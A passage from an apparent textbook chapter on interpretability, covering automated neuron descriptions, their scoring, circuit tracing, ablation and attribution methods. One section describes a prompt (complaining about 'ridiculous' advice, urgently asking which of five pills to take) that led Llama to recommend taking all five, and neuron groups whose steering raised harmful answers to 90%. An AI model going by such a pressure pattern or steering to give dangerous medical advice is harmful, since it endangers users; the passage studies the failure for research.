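A language model can describe a neuron without any labelled concepts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They collected the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, showed them to GPT-4 and asked for a short description. To score it, they used GPT-4 as a simulator, which read the description and some text and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

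r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons and that more than 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

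The procedure was expensive but soon became cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions and applied it to every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

A single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague or to leave out some of the neuron's meanings, so NeuronScope (Liu et al., January 2026) generates several. It first uses GPT-4o to draft a broad description, then splits the draft into separate conditions, such as "activates when the symbol # appears". It groups conditions with similar wording and takes one representative from each group. It then rewrites each representative for up to five rounds, generating eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

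Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting improved the average score in every layer, for example from 0.517 to 0.619 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B.

Those scores compare NeuronScope with a version that skips the rewriting, so they support the rewriting but not the splitting. The counts of meanings are also doubtful. For one Llama neuron, the three "meanings" are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and town names in general. The second includes the first, and the third includes both, so the neuron might just respond to town names, some more strongly than others.

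### How accurate the descriptions are

A high score from a simulator doesn't guarantee a good description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing things that fit the description and searched a large body of text for things that activated the neuron. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.

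They measured precision and recall with the roles reversed from k-sparse probing, because the description predicts the neuron's activation. Precision is the share of examples fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating examples that fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron that was described as responding to days of the week didn't activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence, but did activate on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations, since GPT-4 had written the descriptions from strong ones. But the low precision means that many examples fitting a description didn't activate the neuron at all.

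Huang and colleagues explain that such descriptions could have scored so well because the simulator's test used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The mistake would almost never show up, so the description would get a perfect score despite a precision of only 0.5.

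Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the choice of score more generally. They imagine six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds only to the pets:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for any scoring method. One test deletes a random half of the correct labels for a neuron, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. A sound method should score the altered labels lower.

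Only five of 18 methods reliably passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation passed when the test examples were a random sample. When half of them were chosen for their strong activations, as in the test Bills and colleagues used, the score fell for only about 60% of neurons after the extra labels were added. Such sampling therefore favours descriptions that are too broad.

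Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a further problem in the same data. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. The published files list the five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those texts and 0 for every other token gave an average correlation of 0.227 without using the description. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have exploited it. Still, a score of 0.160 does not necessarily mean that a description identifies the right tokens, because picking out the right texts is enough to beat it.

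The descriptions do contain some information. A different simulator scored 0.197 when Chen gave it the same descriptions, but only 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among neurons. Chen did not show that published rankings of features or methods are wrong. In practice, researchers should report each score next to the best score they can get without reading the description.

Some of the trouble comes from the vagueness of ordinary language. The description of one GPT-2 XL neuron, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions include the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

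### Token rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules from a model's weights instead of summarising examples. The rules describe SAE features of attention head outputs in GPT-2 small, so the results don't carry over directly to MLP neurons.

An attention head works on one token at a time. It divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. Each token has a value score, which measures how strongly it pushes a given output feature up or down, and the feature's strength depends on the total of share × value score over all the tokens. Friedman and colleagues describe three kinds of rule that can result:

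- A skip-gram rule makes a feature active when one token follows another, with any number of tokens between them. One feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An absence rule keeps a feature inactive when a particular distractor is present, even though the rest of the pattern is there.
- A counting rule makes the activation depend on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times.

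One method for finding a feature's skip-gram rules takes the 100 input features with the highest value scores and pairs each with the 100 current-token features that direct the most attention to it. It ranks these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by a gradient-based estimate of importance, and predicts that the output feature will be active if any of the top pairs is present. About 100 of these rules described most features well, though the results were worse in later layers.

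An absence rule works by diverting attention. One feature is usually active at the "com" that ends a web address, because "com" attends to the earlier "://", which has a value score of 0.119. But "com" attends more strongly to "twitter", which has a value score of −0.007. Suppose that "://" normally gets 80% of the attention and that no other token contributes to the total. The total is then 0.8 × 0.119, or about 0.095. If "twitter" gets 60% and "://" only 20%, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007, or about 0.020. The feature therefore responds to web addresses except those containing "twitter".

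Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for more in higher layers. These counts come from the weights, so some of the distractors may rarely matter in practice. In real text, between 5% and 25% of the examples with a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. Inserting distractors into texts that activated first-layer features reduced the activations, and each extra copy reduced them further.

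Nobody could find the "twitter" rule by reading the texts that activate the feature most. Those texts would contain many web addresses and no "twitter", but they would also lack thousands of irrelevant words. Randomly chosen texts don't help either, because few of them contain a web address. The informative texts are near misses, which contain the whole pattern but don't activate the feature. The usual procedure never shows them to the person or model writing the description.

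These rules are easy to read only in the first layer, where each input feature corresponds closely to particular tokens. In later layers, a rule refers to features that themselves need descriptions. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on each feature's strongest activations and on random texts where the feature was inactive, a method they acknowledge favours recall over precision.

### What a description leaves out

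All these methods describe what makes a unit active, not what the unit does to the rest of the network. In the example network, "x3" describes h3 perfectly, but h3 has no effect on the answer. If we look only at the highest activations, h1 and h2 both get the formula "x1 AND x2", yet h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might cause the next word to begin with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

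Huang and colleagues tested whether the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons could at least identify the neurons that matter for a task. For example, the model correctly continues "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, copying their activations from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by directly measuring which tokens activated them had far more effect, so the descriptions had missed information that was present in the activations. Even then, it took hundreds of neurons to change the model's behaviour, and the researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough.

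One remedy is to judge a unit by its effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces intervention scoring, which tests whether people or models can interpret the effects of changing an SAE feature. It accounts for some features that input-based methods miss.

For neurons in the last hidden layer, the output weights directly show each neuron's effect on the answer. Mu and Andreas used these weights to study a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and its weights favoured the answer "contradiction". Together, the formula and the weights showed that the network was using a crude shortcut. Such shortcuts seem to have been common, because the network was less accurate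 when the neurons with the best-fitting formulas were active (a correlation of −0.60). A neuron in an earlier layer has no direct connection to the answer, so its effect depends on all the neurons it passes through.

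## Tracing a circuit through individual neurons

A neuron's effect on the answer depends on the neurons it works with, so we need to follow that effect through the whole network. Circuit tracing starts from one behaviour and works backwards. It lists the neurons involved and the connections between them, and measures how much of the behaviour they account for.

### The procedure

Researchers first choose a behaviour narrow enough to measure. Arora and colleagues worked mainly on subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder examples put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries".

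The behaviour also needs a metric. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The metric here is the logit difference, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. A neuron that raises both logits equally, perhaps because a verb is likely to come next, does not change the difference.

The rest of the procedure has four steps:

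1. Score every neuron by how much it contributes to the metric, on average over a training set (300 pairs of sentences in this case). The same neuron at two different tokens gets two scores, since it may play a different role at each.
2. Keep the highest-scoring neurons.
3. Score the connections between them, called edges, and keep the strongest.
4. Switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives on new examples (40 pairs).

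### Switching neurons off

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Zero ablation is simpler, but if a neuron's activation is rarely near 0, setting it to 0 may put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation keeps the neuron at a typical level and removes only the information its activation carries about the current input.

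Researchers run the network four ways and average the metric m over the examples each time. They leave the network intact (full), keep only the circuit C and ablate the other neurons (only C), ablate the circuit and keep the others (without C), or ablate every neuron (none). Two scores follow:

faithfulness = [m(only C) − m(none)] / [m(full) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(without C) − m(none)] / [m(full) − m(none)]

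A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower score is better. If completeness is well above 0, the other neurons can produce much of the behaviour without the circuit, so the circuit is missing some of the neurons that contribute to it.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit we find. In the example network with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, we use the output y, which is 1, as the metric. Over all eight inputs, the average of h1 is 1 and the average of h2 is 0.25.

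| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | zero | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | zero | 0 | 1 |
| h1 | mean | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | mean | 1 | 0 |

With zero ablation, h1 is a perfect circuit and h2 is useless, because h2 is already 0 on this input and setting it to 0 changes nothing. With mean ablation, h2 is the perfect circuit and h1 is useless, because h1 is already at its average and h2 is not. The two methods compare the input with different baselines, so neither result is wrong.

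Averaging over examples can also hide errors. Suppose the metric is y when the right answer is "exactly one" and −y when it isn't. Under mean ablation, h2 alone has a faithfulness of 1 over all eight inputs, even though the ablated network gets two of them wrong. The ablated network's metric is 1 too low when x1 and x2 are both off and 1 too high when both are on, so the errors cancel.

### Estimating each neuron's contribution

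The most direct way to score a neuron is to ablate it alone and measure the change in the metric. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each needs a separate test at every token. Researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation, ∂m/∂a, is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation rises slightly. A single backward pass, which is also used in training to adjust weights, gives the gradients for all neurons at once.

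The simplest attribution score is activation times gradient:

score = a × ∂m/∂a

In the example network, the gradient of y is 1 for h1 and −2 for h2. When x1 and x2 are both 1, h1 scores 2 × 1 = +2 and h2 scores 1 × (−2) = −2, and the two cancel to give an output of 0. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, h1 scores +1 and h2 scores 0, but the network's output is "exactly one" only because h2 is off. If h2 were 1, y would be −1. This method always gives a score of zero to a neuron that is off, even when the output depends on that neuron being off.

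We can solve this problem with a counterfactual input, which is a similar input with a different answer, such as "The parent" for "The parents". We replace a in the formula with a − a′, where a′ is the neuron's activation on the counterfactual. If the input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and the counterfactual has both equal to 1, h1 scores (1 − 2) × 1 = −1. h2 scores (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2, so it now gets credit for being off. The total is 1, which is exactly how much higher y is on the input than on the counterfactual.

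Gradients have another weakness when a nonlinear function lies between the thing we score and the output. Suppose we score the inputs x1 and x2 when both are 1. A small increase in either one raises h1 and h2 equally, and y falls because h2 has a weight of −2. Each input therefore has a gradient of −1 and a score of −1. The scores add up to −2, but y is 0, the same as when both inputs are off.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input:

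score = (a − a′) × average gradient between a′ and a

If x1 and x2 rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is +1 for the first half of the path, while h2 is still off, and −1 for the second half. The average is 0, so each input scores 0, and the total matches the change in y. In the original method, the total always matches the change in the output. Arora and colleagues used a variant that treats the neurons' activations as inputs, so the totals may not always match. Their variant also took ten backward passes, and integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models.

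RelP, which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, which is the multiplier's value on the current input. For example, Llama's neurons use SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. An ordinary gradient accounts for how σ(z) changes with z, but RelP holds σ(z) constant. It does the same with the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream before each block.

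One nonlinear step remains, because each gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Activation times gradient credits 6 to each sum, for a total of 12, twice the product. RelP halves these gradients, so each sum gets 3. With this correction, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

The frozen version of the model is used only to compute scores, and the ablation tests use the original. Because freezing keeps the shares of attention constant, a RelP score can't show why the model attended to one token and not another.

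RelP also did well on a benchmark for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark measures error as the distance between faithfulness and 1, across circuits of different sizes. On five tasks with Llama 3.1, RelP had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random choices. But ordinary gradients with counterfactual inputs also averaged 0.08, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer RelP to this simpler method. The single-neuron experiments below are stronger evidence for RelP.

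### Scoring the connections

To score an edge, we measure how much one neuron contributes to another's activation, then multiply by the share of the output that passes through the second neuron. If the edge runs from neuron s to neuron t,

edge score = (as × ∂at/∂as) × (score of t) / at

Suppose x1 and x2 are both 1 in the example network. x1 contributes 1 to h1, which has an activation of 2 and a score of +2, so this edge scores 1 × 2/2 = +1. x1 also contributes 1 to h2, which has an activation of 1 and a score of −2, so that edge scores −2. The two edge scores sum to −1, the same score that activation times gradient gave x1. They also show that x1 raises the output through h1 and lowers it by twice as much through h2.

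Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 candidate edges per example among the top 1,000 neurons. Their best method counted only direct effects by blocking gradients through intervening MLP blocks. Getting faithfulness above 80% required about 100,000 edges, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram, even though the list of neurons is fairly short.

### Why many researchers trace learned features

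Until recently, many researchers saw no hope of analysing circuits made of individual neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued in 2024 that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which would make such a circuit too large to analyse.

They proposed tracing the features of a transcoder instead. Whereas an SAE rebuilds the same activations it receives, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It does this with a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once. A transcoder can therefore replace the block, and we can trace a circuit through the transcoder's features.

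In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to an 18-layer language model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which takes the input of each MLP block and predicts the outputs of that block and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, and tracing that model on one prompt gives an attribution graph. In graphs made with *circuit-tracer*, a software library for this method, the nodes are input tokens, active features, output logits and errors, and the edges are the direct effects between them.

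The error nodes account for whatever the transcoder fails to predict. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways of handling these errors. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions as they are, so its behaviour may differ from the original model's. A local replacement model adds the error back, which restores the original MLP outputs on the prompt being studied.

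If each feature has one clear meaning and few are active, an attribution graph should be much easier to read than a graph of neurons. But the error nodes have no interpretation, and someone has to train the transcoder. The replacement model may also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. Since its features can write directly to later layers, it might use one connection where the original model takes several steps.

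### A sparse circuit of neurons

Arora and colleagues found that neurons had done so badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had used the outputs of the MLP block, after the matrix W2 (the down-projection) has mixed the neurons together. Those outputs have no privileged basis, whereas the activations before W2 do.

With integrated gradients, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP eliminated that difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Activations also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers scored neurons without counterfactual sentences, whether they tested the circuits with zero or mean ablation. Using activations also made circuits much smaller in the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion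 and 9 billion parameters.

These experiments ablate neurons but leave the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism of agreement. The comparison with learned features is also incomplete, because Arora and colleagues used SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, but not cross-layer transcoders. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features only with neurons selected by activation, not by attribution. A fair comparison of neurons and transcoder features would trace the same behaviour in the same model and use the same scoring method.

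The neurons in these circuits seem relevant to grammar. Arora and colleagues looked at a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and distinguished singular from plural nouns. At "cars", just before the verb, they were mostly in the last few layers and distinguished verb forms. One neuron was active on plural nouns in several languages, and another was active just before forms of the verb "be".

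Automatic descriptions often missed this. Neurons in gated MLP blocks can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron gets two descriptions. For the highest-scoring neuron at "secretaries", the positive description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and the negative one mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers looked at the texts themselves and found that the neuron's strongest negative activations were on plural subjects in English. Knowing which behaviour the neuron contributed to made its role easier to recognise.

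### From Dallas to Austin

A more ambitious test uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer Austin, a model may first have to work out that Dallas is in Texas. Ameisen and colleagues had studied this kind of question with transcoder features. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

They had no counterfactual questions, so they compared each activation with zero. Their metric was the sum of the five highest logits for the next token. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of this total, except for 12 that were active on every dataset and at many tokens. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers then read the neurons' automatic descriptions, chose 23 that seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

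| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 6 | the idea of a capital, in English or in several languages |
| state | 6 | the idea of a state, or of statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| say a capital | 4 | contexts where the name of a capital comes next |
| say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", among others |

The groups matched those the earlier study had found in a different model with a different kind of unit. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers knew what they were looking for when they selected neurons, and they left out 234 of the 257.

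Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in one group by a constant between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely next token. Steering five of the six groups changed the answer in a way that fitted their supposed role. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth, the state group, never changed the top answer. Perhaps the word "state" doesn't matter much once the model has connected Dallas with Texas, or perhaps other neurons do the same job.

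Multiplying an activation by −4 may push it far outside its normal range, and the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group. Their results therefore show that five groups can control the answer, but not how much each normally contributes.

They next looked at a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, across all 50 questions. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, which was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the model had identified the state, and this neuron helped turn the state into its capital. In the GPT-2 XL experiments described earlier, Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron was enough. One difference is that Huang and colleagues didn't choose neurons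 by their measured contribution to the answer.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Sorting neurons by hand is slow and leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work. It traces a circuit with RelP for each prompt in a dataset, groups neurons that play similar roles, and has language models describe the groups.

It represents a neuron's role on a prompt with two lists of numbers. The first gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the top output logits. The input list can include distant tokens, which often matter. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the previous eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

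ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input lists, p, and of their output lists, q. It replaces negative values with 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if they have both similar causes and similar effects. In the example network with both inputs on, h1 and h2 have identical input lists, but one raises y and the other lowers it. Their similarity is 0, so ADAG would tend to keep them apart, which is sensible because their effects would cancel if we steered them together.

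For each pair of neurons, ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts where both appear. It then passes the averages to a standard clustering algorithm, which sorts the neurons into as many groups as the user chooses. With 64 groups on the capitals questions, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had opposite effects, compared with 10% of pairs for k-means, a common clustering method.

To describe each group, one language model proposes descriptions of its inputs and outputs, and another, the simulator, uses them to predict the numbers in the lists. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, predictions from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input scores, against 0.78 for an expert's descriptions. For output scores, the figures were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison gives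 the language model an advantage, because its descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, chosen using the same simulator that produced the final scores.

ADAG found much the same circuit for the Dallas question without human help. The model normally answered "Austin", with a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting most other groups to zero individually had little effect.

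Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a prompt that can make Llama give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, says five pills are left over from breakfast, and urgently wants to know which to take. In one reply, the model recommended taking all five at once. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then steered each group and sampled 50 answers to the original prompt. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful.

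| Group's label | Harmful answers, group set to zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The first two rows make sense. Neurons that respond to "pills" seem to steer the model towards a safe answer, while neurons that respond to "ridiculous" have the opposite effect. However, setting the "pills" group to zero also made 21% of the model's answers incoherent, up from 5%.

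The result in the third row contradicts the group's label. If these neurons deflected dangerous questions, turning them off should have produced more harmful answers, but it produced none. ADAG traced the circuits only from the point where the answer begins, while the steering affected the whole answer, so the label may describe only part of what the group does. Arora and colleagues think the neurons in the last row have a general role in following instructions. A label can summarize the traced scores reasonably well and still fail to predict the effect of steering.

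### How much a neuron means

A short list of neurons explains little if the neurons are unintelligible. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are intelligible and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons. One example is an Inception v1 neuron known for responding to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

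Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

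What counts as one job is debatable, and the essay notes that the percentage depends on this and on how many weak activations one includes. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth from one meaning to a neighbouring one, but a stricter judge might call the neuron polysemantic. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis, and *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is currently understood.

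The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced small circuits around individual neurons and found that most neurons had one dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic.

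Their written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the negative examples were random text, which made the task easier, as it did for the probes discussed earlier. In a more demanding test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that contributes "John" in questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts share only the name, which the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%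 of the sampled cases or fewer. Many neurons that seem polysemantic from their inputs may therefore be much simpler in their outputs.

Even if each neuron is simple, there may be too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures cover everything the model does at a token, so they don't conflict with a circuit of 200 neurons for one point of grammar. However, they suggest that a full account of even one prediction would be enormous. inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure of 7.8% of neurons kept leaves out an expert that is always on. Counting it raises the share to about 18%.

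Training an extra tool still helps with some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons were usually worse at this than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

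## Testing whether a circuit is the right explanation

A circuit with good faithfulness and completeness scores can still mislead us. The scores may depend on how we ablated the neurons, and a very different circuit might have scored just as well.

### Ablating the example network

We can test the example network with zero ablation, with mean ablation (which holds h1 at 1 and h2 at 0.25), or with resample ablation, which gives a neuron the value it has on an input drawn at random from the eight. The network's accuracy, normally 100%, is then:

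| Neurons ablated | Zero | Mean | Resample (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 50% | 75% | 69% |
| h2 | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| h1 and h2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| h3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With zero ablation, h1 looks twice as important as h2, because zeroing h1 lowers accuracy by 50 points and zeroing h2 lowers it by 25. With the other two methods, h1 and h2 look equally important. When h1 is set to 0, y is never above 0, so the network classifies every input as "not exactly one". When h1 is set to 1, y is 1 − 2·h2, and the network is wrong only when x1 and x2 are both off.

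The effects of ablating each neuron alone also don't sum to the effect of ablating both. Zeroing both neurons lowers the score by 50 points, not 75. Once h1 is 0, the answer no longer depends on h2, so zeroing h2 as well doesn't lower the score further.

The result also depends on the metric, because accuracy changes only when an ablation flips an answer. If we measure the average size of the change in y instead, mean ablation gives 0.5 for h1 and 0.75 for h2, so h2 now looks more important. Zero ablation gives 1 for h1 and 0.5 for h2, which reverses the order.

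The result also depends on the choice of counterfactual input. When only x1 is on, we saw that we attributed the answer to h2 if the counterfactual had both inputs on. If the counterfactual has both inputs off, copying h1 from it flips the answer and copying h2 changes nothing. The results differ because h2 distinguishes one input being on from two, and h1 distinguishes one from none.

In a language model, the ablation value can change the size of a circuit severalfold. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ran ACDC, an algorithm that tests the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks one by one and discards those with little effect. With the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of about 353 edges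 when it replaced the discarded signals with signals from altered prompts, and about 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

### When later layers compensate

In a deeper network, ablating one component also changes what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a language model that was recalling facts. Another attention layer then had a larger effect than before, which made up for part of the loss.

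Some of this happens because later components normally cancel part of what earlier ones add. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda imagine an early component that adds x to a token's logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, as if the model had repaired the other 0.7x. They found small sets of MLP neurons that behave this way.

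Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general comes from opposition that existed before the ablation. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually varied the core's signal on a scale λ. At λ = 1, each core neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1, it has the activation it would have on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between the two.

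On this scale, zero ablation can correspond to almost any value of λ. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on "Paris is in France" and 1 on "Paris is in Spain". On the true statement, setting it to 0 means λ = −2, which overshoots the false statement's value. On the false statement, it means λ = 2, which exaggerates the normal signal. Zero ablation would therefore push the model towards "false" both times instead of only removing the information.

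Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later components, including MLP neurons, contributed to the correct verdict at different values of λ. Most followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. It supports the correct verdict less, or opposes it more, when the core's signal is stronger. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the core's signal was lost and then rise. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

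The researchers had picked components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components. The line also holds only for λ between −1 and 1. Still, the result means that an ablation score combines a component's own effect with the response of everything downstream. A neuron with a low score may have a large effect that other neurons normally cancel.

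### Many circuits for one behaviour

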